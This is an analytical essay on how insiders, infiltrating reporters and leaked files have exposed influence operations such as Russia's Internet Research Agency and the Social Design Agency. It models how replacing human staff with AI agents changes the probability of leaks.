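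Small countries and communities become worthwhile targets too. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns that Storm-1516 has run since spring 2025 against Armenia, a country of about three million people. With AI translation, a sponsor doesn't have to hire Armenian speakers to write for such a small audience.

The sponsor still needs people to spread the material, and some of them reveal who paid them. A CNN article cited by Warren and colleagues reports that a pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud.

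## How insiders and infiltrators have exposed operations

Anyone who works inside an influence operation can describe it, and anyone who gets in can record it or copy its files. Between 2013 and 2017, employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) talked to the press, reporters applied for jobs there, and hackers published its emails. Meanwhile, the IRA built up its US desk and campaigned through the 2016 election.

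### Employees who talked

Lyudmila Savchuk worked at the IRA from January to March 2015 in order to expose it. DFRLab's *The Russians Who Exposed Russia’s Trolls* quotes her on the instructions staff received. After a gunman killed the opposition leader Boris Nemtsov that February, for example, commenters had to spread the idea that Nemtsov was responsible for his own death. An outsider could have noticed many similar comments, but only someone inside could report that managers had ordered them.

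Savchuk then sued the IRA under labor law for employing her without a contract. Her real purpose, according to Global Voices' *Russian ‘Troll Factory’ Agrees to Compensate Former Employee* (2015), was to force the company to appear in public. UNIAN's *A Russian Internet propaganda effort on Ukraine exposed* (2015) reports that in August 2015 a St. Petersburg court awarded her the one ruble in damages she had asked for, plus a month's back pay. "We have managed to prove that the trolls exist," she told reporters, though the court refused her request to close the company, according to DW's *Former Kremlin 'troll' wins case against ex-employer* (2015). This tactic works only against operations that still have employees, because a sponsor owes AI agents no wages.

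Vitaly Bespalov was looking for work as a journalist in September 2014 when the IRA phoned him about a job. He told WGBH that he didn't know what the company did. On his first day he learned that he had to rewrite 20 articles a day for fake Ukrainian news sites, changing the "annexation" of Crimea to its "reunification" with Russia. He thought about quitting at once, but stayed for three and a half months to gather material and then published an anonymous article. He could describe the Russian-language departments in detail but knew little about the American one.

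Alan Baskaev worked in the foreign department from November 2014 to April 2015. In a 2017 interview with the Russian channel Dozhd, summarized in The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Troll Describes Night Shift as 'Bacchanalia'*, he said he played a "redneck from Kentucky" and a Black New Yorker in the same shift. He kept 20 accounts on one forum because he expected moderators to ban all but two. He called Yevgeny Prigozhin "our guy who gives us money" but could not say what position Prigozhin held.

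Many employees knew even less about who was in charge. A former worker named Tatiana, quoted in *The Trolls Who Came In From The Cold* (Johnson's Russia List), said that staff knew only their team leader, "the little boss".

Christopher Wylie, who had helped found the British political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, had emails, contracts and invoices that a commenter at a troll farm in St. Petersburg would never have seen. In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times published his evidence that the firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Unlike a troll farm, Cambridge Analytica worked openly for political campaigns, but it kept the source of its data secret.

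AI agents mostly replace people like Savchuk and Bespalov. An automated operation therefore has fewer employees who could expose it, but those who remain are more likely to know as much as Wylie did.

### Reporters who took the jobs

In 2013 Natalya Lvova answered an ad for an "internet operator" in St. Petersburg. She found a team whose members each wrote about 100 political comments a day, and described it in a post on VK, a Russian social network. Two reporters, Alexandra Garmazhapova of Novaya Gazeta and Andrei Soshnikov of the local paper Moy Rayon, then applied for jobs there. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) photocopied applicants' passports but did not check who they were. Soon after Soshnikov left, a manager phoned to ask whether he belonged to the opposition, and he said no.

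Garmazhapova's article appeared on September 9, 2013, about six weeks after the IRA registered as a company. It described the offices, the departments and the topics of the day, and quoted Aleksey Soskovets, the manager who interviewed her, on why he hired people. He told her that software could increase visits to a website, but it worked mechanically, and the search engine Yandex sometimes banned it. Language models can word every comment differently, which removes much of that reason for hiring people.

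Cyber Front Z, a troll farm, recruited people to post in support of the invasion of Ukraine. A Fontanka reporter infiltrated it in 2022 and revealed the pay and quotas that Musser later used. That August, Meta reported removing 45 Facebook accounts and more than 1,000 Instagram accounts linked to the troll farm.

Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that paid people to post against the pro-European government. The organizers recruited on Telegram, offered about $170 a month and told participants to use ChatGPT to help write their posts. The BBC connected the network to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch, and the payments to a Russian state bank. A model could have written all the posts, but the organizers wanted real Moldovans to post them, so they had to recruit strangers.

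A reporter can't apply for a job that an AI agent does, so automation blocks this kind of infiltration more completely than any other. Some jobs, such as lending an account, attending a rally or reading out testimony, still need a local person. A reporter who takes one of these may not learn who the sponsor is, but can record the recruiter and trace the payment.

### Reporters who posed as clients

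Companies that sell influence operations have to talk to strangers to find customers. In 2022 three reporters working with Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based network of investigative journalists, pretended to represent a client who wanted to delay an election in Africa. Over several months they secretly filmed Tal Hanan, an Israeli contractor who called himself "Jorge". He demonstrated software that controlled about 30,000 fake accounts and claimed that his group, which the press named Team Jorge, had worked on 33 presidential-level election campaigns. Hanan denied wrongdoing when the investigation came out in February 2023. The recordings are good evidence that he offered these services and had the software, but the number of campaigns was part of a sales pitch.

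Britain's Channel 4 News had used the same method against Cambridge Analytica. Its reporter posed as a fixer for a rich Sri Lankan client and filmed the chief executive, Alexander Nix, suggesting ways to entrap political opponents. The broadcast came within days of Wylie's disclosures.

Posing as a customer should still expose contractors that automate their operations. IntelEye, LKM Company and the Istanbul firm behind the Malaysian platform all used AI for much of the work, but a private contractor still has to show potential customers what it can do. Cheaper operations may also attract more small contractors, who have less time and money to check whether a customer is genuine. The method doesn't work against a state propaganda office that serves only its own government, because such an office doesn't need to find customers.

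### Files that someone copied

In June 2014 BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* described several hundred emails that Anonymous International, a hacker collective, had taken from the IRA. The emails included plans to comment on the websites of Fox News, Politico and other American outlets, and a budget of more than $75,000 for the US project's first month, with 25 employees. An IRA accountant and an accountant at Prigozhin's company Concord had jointly approved payments. Reporters therefore had evidence of the operation's sponsor, budget and American plans more than two years before the 2016 election.

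It is often unclear who is behind a leak like this.

| Files | How they became public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IRA emails, 2014 | A hacker collective gave them to the press and posted them online | Hackers |
| Zhanggong propaganda office emails, 2014 | An anonymous blogger released them | Unknown |
| i-Soon, 2024 | Someone uploaded them to the code-sharing site GitHub | Unknown, perhaps an employee |
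| Social Design Agency, 2024 | An anonymous source gave them to European news outlets | Hackers, according to that source |
| GoLaxy, 2025 | A colleague sent a researcher a link to them | Apparently an employee |
| Social Design Agency, 2026 | The news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained them | Unknown |

i-Soon was a Chinese hacking contractor that also marketed a tool for steering opinion on Twitter. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China’s APT Menace* (2024) quotes two analysts who think an unhappy employee leaked its files. In the leaked chats, staff complained about low pay and long hours, and the files appeared on the first working day after the Chinese New Year. But an intruder could have copied the same chats and chosen the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* also lists a rival contractor and a foreign intelligence agency as possible sources, and the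 cybersecurity company HarfangLab could not rule out an intrusion.

The evidence for an inside source is somewhat better for GoLaxy, a Beijing company that offers to sway public opinion with AI. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to a set of PDFs in Chinese. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were. They were 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that an employee upset about wages and working conditions had apparently leaked them.

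The documents covered influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, work for China's main spy agency, and profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. They also described a "Smart Propaganda System" that could supposedly follow political debates and respond to them in real time. GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called the newspaper's information about it "misinformation". Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

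GoLaxy employed nearly 1,000 people, about as many as the highest estimates for the IRA. Not all of them would have worked on influence operations, but a sponsor that buys automated propaganda from such a company may be replacing its own insiders with the contractor's, including engineers who can be as unhappy about their pay as commenters.

The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm that works for Vladimir Putin's administration, has had two large leaks. According to RFE/RL's *Leaked Records Detail Vast Russian Influence Campaign Targeting Ukraine, EU*, the source of the 2024 files told journalists that hackers had broken into the firm. Ukrinform's *Putin’s troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU* reports that European intelligence sources judge the files authentic.

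The 2024 files show that partial automation does not protect an operation from a leak. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that the SDA claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year. Its records listed only eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". Eight people would have had to write about 35,000 comments each per day, so if the total is even roughly right, software posted nearly all of them. The leak still contained the firm's quotas, its instructions to commenters and its goals.

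The second leak, in May 2026, came from a chat platform used by both SDA employees and Kremlin officials. gnidaproject concludes in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* that the screenshots very likely came from the account of Sofia Zakharova, the official who supervised the work. The public evidence doesn't show whether the leaker already had access to her account or broke into it.

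Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) found in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that these files covered vandalism as well as online propaganda. One was a photographic report on leaving pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centers in and around Paris. Another was a plan to deface a monument to Charles de Gaulle, which required the vandals to believe they were working for a Ukrainian charity. If arrested, they would have sincerely named the wrong sponsor. The planning document did not name the charity as the real client, so in this case a file could reveal a deception that the participants did not know about.

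Copying an operation's files should remain possible however few people it employs. In December 2025 hackers broke into Micord, a Russian technology company that had worked on an AI tool for the FSB security service to track the media. They didn't need anyone at Micord to cooperate. According to OCCRP's *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*, the hackers passed the files to a rights group, which gave them to reporters.

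Automation may give hackers more to copy. Managers could give IRA commenters their tasks by word of mouth, but a sponsor has to give AI agents written instructions, and many agents also keep logs or memory files. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write performance reviews about their work, which exposed internal documents to OpenAI. But a small team has fewer computers to protect and fewer employees who might click on a malicious link.

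### Claims that need checking

In January 2022 the Indian news site The Wire reported that people linked to the country's ruling party were using a secret app called Tek Fog to manipulate Twitter trends and take over inactive WhatsApp accounts. The investigation began with an anonymous Twitter user who claimed to be an unhappy employee of the party's technology department. The Wire's reporters saw the app only in screenshots and recordings from their sources. The Wire withdrew the series that October, after retracting stories about Meta that one of the same researchers had worked on.

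The story was believable partly because unhappy employees had exposed real operations. Those cases also make it easy to invent an employee of this kind. Generative AI makes screenshots and documents easier to fake, so reporters have more reason to check them against evidence a forger could not control.

Real insiders can make doubtful claims too. Baskaev told Dozhd that the IRA had hired a Hillary Clinton look-alike to make a sex tape, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia’s Troll Factory Made ‘Hillary Clinton’ Sex Tape, Ex-Worker Claims*. His account of the forums is easier to believe because it resembles what other employees described. Three former staff members also confirmed to Dozhd the name of the manager who ran the American department. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the leaked files were genuine.

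These checks depend on finding a second insider. If an operation has only one or two people, reporters may have no colleague to ask about an insider's account and could struggle to tell whether it is true. They would need bank records, files or platform data instead.

Authentic documents can also contain false claims, because contractors such as the SDA write reports to impress clients. The SDA measured its success partly by whether the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) reached 20% in the polls, though German voters had many other reasons to support or reject the party. After the 2024 European elections, the firm noted the gains of right-wing parties and declared its social media campaign a "serious success". A report in the 2026 leak credited a fake story about a Dubai apartment with a possible 86 million views, but RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy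 Dubai Apartment Hoax* notes that no one could independently verify the number.

Cambridge Analytica made similar boasts. The UK Information Commissioner's Office examined the company's servers and found in 2020 that it had mostly used off-the-shelf analytical tools, and that some of its staff had worried about its leaders' public claims about their influence. Wylie's evidence about the data was sound, but the popular belief that the firm could control voters was unfounded.

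### Sponsor, budget and intent

Outsiders can often find an operation's accounts by comparing posts, and platforms can also see where users log in from. It is harder to find out who ordered the work, how much they paid and what they hoped to achieve. For several operations, this information came mainly from people inside them.

| Fact | What people or files from inside revealed | How much outsiders could have learned |
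|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Concord's role at the IRA; Kremlin supervision of the SDA | Something, from company registers, spending records or intelligence |
| Budget | The IRA's monthly costs, half of them in cash | Advertising spending, but not the payroll |
| Intent | The SDA's polling targets for Germany and France | Only guesses based on the content |
| Method | Quotas, scripts and the order to blame Nemtsov for his own murder | Patterns in the posts |

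Most of the evidence about sponsors and budgets came from files rather than from what junior staff said. The IRA's hacked emails connected it to Concord in 2014, three years before Baskaev called Prigozhin the man with the money. The FBI later filed an affidavit citing the SDA's notes on at least 20 meetings with the presidential administration.

However, the files don't always identify the sponsor or author. RFE/RL links the Dubai apartment story to the SDA, while gnidaproject attributes the wider campaign about Zelenskyy's supposed corruption to Storm-1516, which it believes coordinated with Zakharova. Both could be right if the groups worked together. Laine and colleagues caution that many of the files have no clear author, so readers can't always tell whether a plan came from the SDA, the Kremlin or someone else.

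In some countries, outsiders can also consult public procurement records. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a study of Chinese influence contractors, combined such records with the GoLaxy documents. A government that buys propaganda tools through public tenders may reveal its role without a leak, although the records won't necessarily show what the tools were for.

### How many exposures begin inside

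There appears to be no published count of the influence operations insiders have exposed, but a rough comparison suggests that the share is small. Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations between 2016 and early 2023. In the cases in this section, employees, infiltrators or leaked files revealed influence operations involving eight organizations or networks, or nine with i-Soon. Even if the true number were three times as high, inside exposures would still be a minority.

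The comparison is imprecise because the platforms counted networks of accounts, while a leak usually exposes an organization that may run many networks. Some of the inside cases also came after early 2023. Platforms sometimes begin an investigation with a tip or a news report, so a takedown can depend on an insider the public never hears about.

All nine of Anthropic's influence cases rest mainly on what the company could see of its customers' activity. That evidence can be detailed, but it often does not identify the sponsor, as with LKM's news sites and the Bangladeshi fake news. An employee or an accountant might have been able to name the sponsors in those two cases.

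Losing insiders would therefore probably reduce the number of detected operations only slightly. It would do more to reduce what the public learns about those operations.

### Whether exposure stopped the operations

The early reports about the IRA did not stop it. By the summer of 2015 the Russian press had published its address, its methods and its connection to Prigozhin. Over roughly the following year its American department tripled, according to Mother Jones.

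Part of the problem was that, according to DFRLab, the United States largely ignored the Russian reporting until January 2017, when US intelligence agencies named the IRA in a report on election interference. On September 6, 2017, almost exactly four years after Garmazhapova's article, Facebook announced that it had deleted 470 accounts. The early disclosures also contained much more information about the company than about the accounts it ran. A fuller list of its most effective accounts came out only that October, when the Russian outlet RBC published one from a leak.

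In February 2017 someone put internal IRA documents about the US operation up for auction on a Russian "information exchange", but nobody bid, according to Raw Story's *Russia's 'troll farm' helped incite a violent Confederate rally in Georgia* (2018). A year later, The Daily Beast's *Secret Documents From Russia’s Election Trolls Leak* used leaked IRA files to connect the agency to two more American rallies. By April 2018 the IRA's main trolling operation had moved to a seven-story office building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018).

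The SDA also survived. The United States sanctioned it in March 2024 and seized 32 web domains connected to its work that September, the month the first leak became public. The firm kept running operations throughout 2025 and had eight projects planned for 2026.

The first leak made the SDA's managers suspicious. Zakharova demanded to know why the firm's head, Ilya Gambashidze, had taken notes at closed meetings, and asked the firm's security manager how "a foreign intelligence agency" had got into the network. Staff physically disconnected the webcams and microphones in office laptops, and someone reported to Zakharova on how often Gambashidze came to the office. The second leak included the chats about these precautions.

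Precautions like these slow an operation down even when they fail to prevent leaks. If managers stop taking notes, people forget or misunderstand what they agreed. The second leak came shortly after the United Kingdom had imposed sanctions on 49 people who worked for the SDA, including writers, translators and video makers. Freezing bank accounts and restricting travel would not affect AI agents that do those jobs.

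In China, the exposure of i-Soon seems to have led to more investigation of the leak than of the company. Chinese police looked into how the files leaked, according to TechRadar's *Massive leak reveals extent of China's foreign hacking activities*. American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees in March 2025 but could not easily arrest people in China. GoLaxy removed references to its government security work from its website after The New York Times contacted it.

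Cambridge Analytica is the clearest case of exposure ending an operation. In May 2018, less than two months after Wylie's disclosures, it announced that it was closing because the publicity had driven away almost all of its customers. It depended on clients who cared about their reputations, and it worked in countries where regulators could search its offices. The IRA and the SDA, by contrast, had a sponsor willing to keep paying after their exposure.

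For a sponsor like that, automation also makes recovering from exposure cheaper. If reporters name its staff and publish its address, a troll farm may have to move, recruit more carefully and train replacements. An operation that uses AI agents can change its company name, buy new accounts and give the same model the same instructions, though it still loses any audience its old accounts had built.

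## How the chance of a leak depends on the number of people

How much safer a sponsor is with fewer insiders depends on how likely each of them is to talk.

Suppose an operation has N insiders, and each has the same chance, q, of leaking in a given year, whatever the others do. One insider stays silent for the year with probability 1 − q, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one leak in the year is therefore:

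1 − (1 − q)^N

When N × q is well below 1, the chance of a leak is close to N × q, so halving the staff roughly halves it. Over t years with the same staff, the exponent becomes N × t.

Under the earlier cost assumptions, producing ten million posts a year takes about 333 people if they write the posts by hand, 74 if they review a model's drafts, and perhaps 5 if nobody reads the drafts before posting. If q is one in a thousand, the yearly chance of a leak is about 28% with 333 insiders, 7% with 74 and 0.5% with 5. Over five years, the chances rise to 81%, 31% and 2.5%.

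The one in a thousand is only an assumption. Nobody has measured q for a troll farm.

### Grimes's four in a million

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) made a widely reported attempt to estimate q, to find out whether huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay secret. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. He then calculated a minimum q from the number of people and years involved.

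| Secret | People | Years | Minimum q, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, which Edward Snowden exposed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about four in a million. At that rate, a Moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

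At the same rate per person, small groups seem very unlikely to leak. The yearly chance of a leak would be 0.14% with 333 insiders, 0.03% with 74 and 0.002% with 5. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that 100 conspirators would have to keep a secret for about 7,327 years before the chance of exposure reached 95%.

But Grimes deliberately chose a low q. He counted each agency's entire staff as conspirators, which makes each person look more discreet. If people that discreet could not hide a faked Moon landing, less discreet people could not either. A minimum value of q is enough for that argument, but it can't show that a small group is safe, because the true q may be far higher.

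### Errors and objections

Grimes had also modeled secrets whose keepers gradually die or disappear. Three days after the article came out, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that he had put a changing headcount into a formula that works only for a constant one. As a result, for 5,000 conspirators whose number halved every ten years, the cumulative chance of exposure rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula by adding up the risk over time. His estimates of q did not change because they assumed a constant headcount.

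Even after the correction, the formula uses the probability that someone leaks in a year as the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't exceed 1, so even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, the formula would give only a 63% chance of exposure within a year. In 2016 Grimes estimated that a vaccine conspiracy of 736,000 people would take 3.15 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, estimated only 45 weeks for 886,640 drug company employees. Most of that difference comes from calculating by the week instead of by the year. The choice hardly matters for a few hundred people and a small q.

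The headcounts matter much more. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that PRISM may have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens. If 300 people knew about it, Grimes's method gives a q of about four in 10,000, a hundred times his figure. The FBI estimate is just as sensitive to the headcount. Grimes notes that only 28 agents did the discredited hair analysis. If they were the only insiders, q would be about four in a thousand.

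The choice of cases pushes q upward instead. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that exposed secrets can't be used to estimate how often secrets come out, because nobody can count the ones still hidden. Grimes conceded that this might make his q too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than offset it. Hagen also disputes the 25 years used for Tuskegee, since officials had deceived the men from the start, 40 years before the exposure. Using 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate of q to 2.6 in a million.

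Hagen's other main objection is that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden did. These disclosures had little effect, and Hagen thinks this is because Snowden was the one who had proof. Grimes's q therefore measures leaks that people believed and acted on, which are rarer than leaks in general.

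### A range for the Internet Research Agency

The record of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) suggests a much higher q. The company registered in mid-2013, and by 2018, about four and a half years later, at least seven former employees had talked about it: Savchuk, Burkhard, Mindiyarov, Bespalov, Baskaev, a woman known only as Tatiana and an unnamed man from the foreign department.

The yearly rate is the number of people who talked divided by the number of person-years in which someone could have talked. Turnover makes the person-years hard to estimate, because people who quit still know what they saw. Most of those who talked had stayed for two to six months, but the average stay was probably longer, because people who dislike a job tend to leave early.

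If a company has N posts and people stay T years on average, N/T people leave each year. Over t years, current and former staff together have N × (t + t²/(2T)) person-years in which they could leak. With 500 posts and an average stay of one year, this is about 7,300 person-years over four and a half years.

| Estimate | People who talked | Posts | Who could have talked | Person-years | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
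| Low | 5 | 800 | Current and former staff, with an average stay of six months | 19,800 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Middle | 7 | 500 | Current and former staff, with an average stay of one year | 7,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| High | 15 | 250 | Current staff only | 1,100 | 1 in 75 |

The low count leaves out Savchuk, who took the job to expose the company, and allows for one person appearing under two names. The high count adds former employees who spoke to Adrian Chen or confirmed details for the Russian channel Dozhd. All three estimates use a constant number of positions, although the company grew.

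Even the low estimate is about 60 times Grimes's q of four in a million, and nearly equals his figure for the FBI laboratory. At that q, the expected number of leaks over 19,800 person-years would have been less than 0.1.

The yearly chance of a leak depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Insiders | Grimes's q | Low IRA estimate | Middle IRA estimate | High IRA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
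| 333 | 0.14% | 8% | 28% | 99% |
| 74 | 0.03% | 2% | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% |

With 333 insiders, a leak within the year could be unlikely or almost certain, depending on q. But at every value of q in the table, a five-person operation is at least 15 times less likely to leak than one with 333 people.

The IRA's q is also probably higher than average, since it became the best-known troll farm partly because its employees talked. Chinese officials who post for the government seem far more discreet. If the rest of China had as many posting agencies per resident as Zhanggong district, with one official posting in each, there would be about 600,000 such officials. At a q of one in a thousand, they would produce about 600 leaks a year, far more than outsiders know of. Grimes's q would produce two or three a year, which is more believable.

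### Where the simple formula fails

The table above assumes a fixed number of insiders, but the number grows as people leave and others replace them. If 333 posts turn over once a year, about 1,330 people know about the operation after three years. At a q of one in a thousand, this raises the yearly chance of a leak from 28% to 74%. A five-person team that stays together still has only five insiders. Replacing staff with AI agents therefore reduces the risk of leaks from former staff as well as current staff.

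Insiders also influence one another. One employee's interview may encourage others to speak, while a harsh punishment may deter everyone from speaking. Suppose q is zero in nine years out of ten and one in a hundred in the tenth, when a scandal makes people more willing to talk. The average is still one in a thousand, but the average yearly chance of at least one leak from 333 people falls from 28% to about 10%, because the leaks are concentrated in the scandal years. For five people it stays at about 0.5%. The staff of 333 is then about 20 times as likely to leak as the team of five, rather than 57 times.

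The formula also treats all insiders as equally informed. A more realistic version would count only the people who know a particular fact. If three of the 333 employees know who the sponsor is, and those three are among the five who remain after AI agents replace the rest, the chance that someone names the sponsor stays at 0.3%, even though the chance that someone describes the fake accounts falls from 28% to 0.5%.

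Intruders need no insider at all. In an older American case, described in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, activists exposed COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against domestic political groups, by stealing files from one of its offices and giving them to the press. If h is the yearly chance that someone steals an operation's files, the chance of exposure by either route is:

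1 − (1 − h)(1 − q)^N

No one knows h either. If h is 5% and q is one in a thousand, cutting the staff from 333 to 5 lowers the yearly risk from 32% to 5.5%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from hackers, so dismissing more people would hardly reduce it.

### Records that leaders need and fear

Shapiro argues in *The terrorist's dilemma* that the leaders of violent covert groups face a conflict between control and secrecy, because the tools they use to manage unreliable members also help governments find them.

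The records can be petty. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to a colleague who had received 75,000 rupees for his family's plane tickets, spent 40,000 and kept the rest. Al-Masri complained that the man had never given his voucher to the accountant. Shapiro and Siegel (2012) quote the letter in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*.

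Such paperwork can be disastrous if police find it. In 1986 French police seized documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them for a series of damaging raids. A year later, police caught one of ETA's leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups, dating back to the 1880s. Fifty-seven described serious problems caused by members who wanted different things, and 25 mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. Memoirists probably leave out dull paperwork, so the true share may be higher.

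Shapiro and Siegel give several reasons for keeping such records:

- An attack can fail through bad luck or lack of effort, and leaders can tell which only by looking at a member's record over time.
- Recruits are scarce, so leaders need punishments milder than expulsion, and these also depend on remembering who did what.
- Leaders often die or go to prison, and anything they haven't written down goes with them.

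A troll farm's managers also have trouble judging how hard their staff work. They can find recruits more easily, because they can advertise, and they are in much less danger. The Internet Research Agency kept extensive records anyway.

A sponsor who replaces 300 commenters with AI agents no longer needs attendance sheets, fines, loyalty tests or payroll, because agents don't pocket travel money or arrive late. But running the agents produces other records, including instructions, memory files and logs. The sponsor can delete the logs, but then has less information for working out why something failed, as does a terrorist leader who keeps no files on members.

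An employee list and a budget can lead to names, bank accounts and the person who pays. An instruction file may describe the campaign's aims and methods in more detail than any troll farm manual, yet contain nothing about the sponsor. If the sponsor uses a contractor, there will still be payment records, because the contractor must send bills and prove that the work was done.

### Who should know what

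Leaders can also limit the damage from a leak by controlling what each member knows. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models this choice mathematically. Each member of a criminal group has some incriminating information, such as an address. Members who reveal theirs to a colleague become easier to punish, and so more likely to cooperate. But if the authorities catch the colleague, they also catch everyone whose information the colleague holds.

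If each member j has an independent chance α_j of being caught directly, then member i's total chance of being caught is:

1 − the product of (1 − α_j) over i and everyone whose capture would expose i

This has the same form as the leak formula, with a separate risk for each person. Here N is the number of people who could give a particular member away, rather than the number in the whole organization.

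In one of Baccara and Bar-Isaac's examples, a group gains 1 when a member reveals information to a colleague and loses 2 when a member is caught. If each has a one in four chance of being caught directly, revealing information adds to the member's risk only when the authorities directly catch the colleague but not the member. The chance of that is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16, so the expected loss is 3/8. This is less than the gain of 1, so revealing the information is worthwhile.

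When all members face similar risks, the best structure is either no exchange of information or separate pairs who know only each other. When the risks differ enough, the members most likely to be caught should reveal their information to the one or two least likely to be caught. If the police find people by watching for criminal activity, the person at the center may do best to take no part in it, to avoid detection.

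The IRA's managers discouraged friendships between departments and kept commenters away from information about the sponsor, which fits the model. But the model covers people the authorities catch, not people who decide to talk. Someone who holds incriminating information about a colleague may reveal it in either case.

AI agents let a sponsor avoid much of this trade-off. An agent works without threats and doesn't need to be told who else is involved. One operator can direct hundreds of agents, whereas a manager of human staff would have had to share information with hundreds of employees. The sponsor no longer faces a small risk of a leak from each of 300 employees, but depends heavily on the operator, who knows nearly everything.

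### Many small operations

A sponsor's risk of a leak depends on the number of people in its own operation, while the public's chance of seeing a leak from any operation depends on the total across all of them. Sixty-seven operations with five people each have 335 insiders. If q is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one insider leaks within a year is about 28%, the same as for a single operation with 333 people.

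A leak from the large operation could expose all of it, while a leak from one of the small ones exposes a sixty-seventh of the total and the other 66 can carry on. The expected time to a leak is about 200 years for each small operation, compared with three or four years for the large one.

This calculation assumes that the small operations have nothing in common. If all 67 bought their software and accounts from the same contractor, an unhappy engineer there or a hacker could expose them all at once.

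Cheap automation may also increase the number of operations. If 200 five-person teams replaced the one large staff, there would be 1,000 insiders, and the yearly chance of at least one leak would rise to 63%. Reporters might then hear from insiders more often, even though each sponsor would face a much smaller chance of a leak.

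## Why insiders speak or stay silent

An insider's yearly chance of leaking is not a fixed trait. It depends on what the person would gain by talking and what they would risk. As a rough rule, an insider speaks if

G + rR > pC

- G is what speaking is worth to the person in itself, because of conscience or a grievance;
- R is the reward on offer, and r is the chance of receiving it;
- p is the chance that the sponsor identifies the person; and
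- C is the cost of retaliation if that happens.

All the terms must be in the same unit, so G and C are each expressed as the sum of money that would matter as much to the person as the thing being measured. People don't calculate this explicitly, and some talk because they are drunk or want attention. But the rule separates what a sponsor can change from what a government can change. For Lyudmila Savchuk, who joined the Internet Research Agency (IRA) to expose it, G was large and R was zero.

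### What rewards and retaliation do in companies

Nobody has measured these terms inside a troll farm. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, a figure that appears to exclude frauds disclosed by management. Auditors revealed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, revealed 7%. These are shares of the frauds that came to light, so they don't show how likely an employee who knows of a fraud is to report it.

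Rewards seem to make insiders much more likely to speak. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the federal government, a person with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry can often bring such a suit. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

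Dyck and colleagues checked whether tighter regulation or flatter hierarchies in health care explained the gap, and neither did. Frivolous suits were also less common in health care, so the rewards don't seem to have attracted many false claims. Still, the whole sample had only 27 employee whistleblowers.

Ten of the 27 whistleblowers (37%) hid their identity, though the study's introduction gives the share as 45%. Of the 17 who gave their names, 82% said they lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many later said they wouldn't do it again. Among the named whistleblowers, 29% had sued for a reward, 35% seemed to want to avoid liability, and 29% were in a dispute over their dismissal. In these disputes, it is often unclear whether the company fired them for speaking up or they spoke up because they had been fired.

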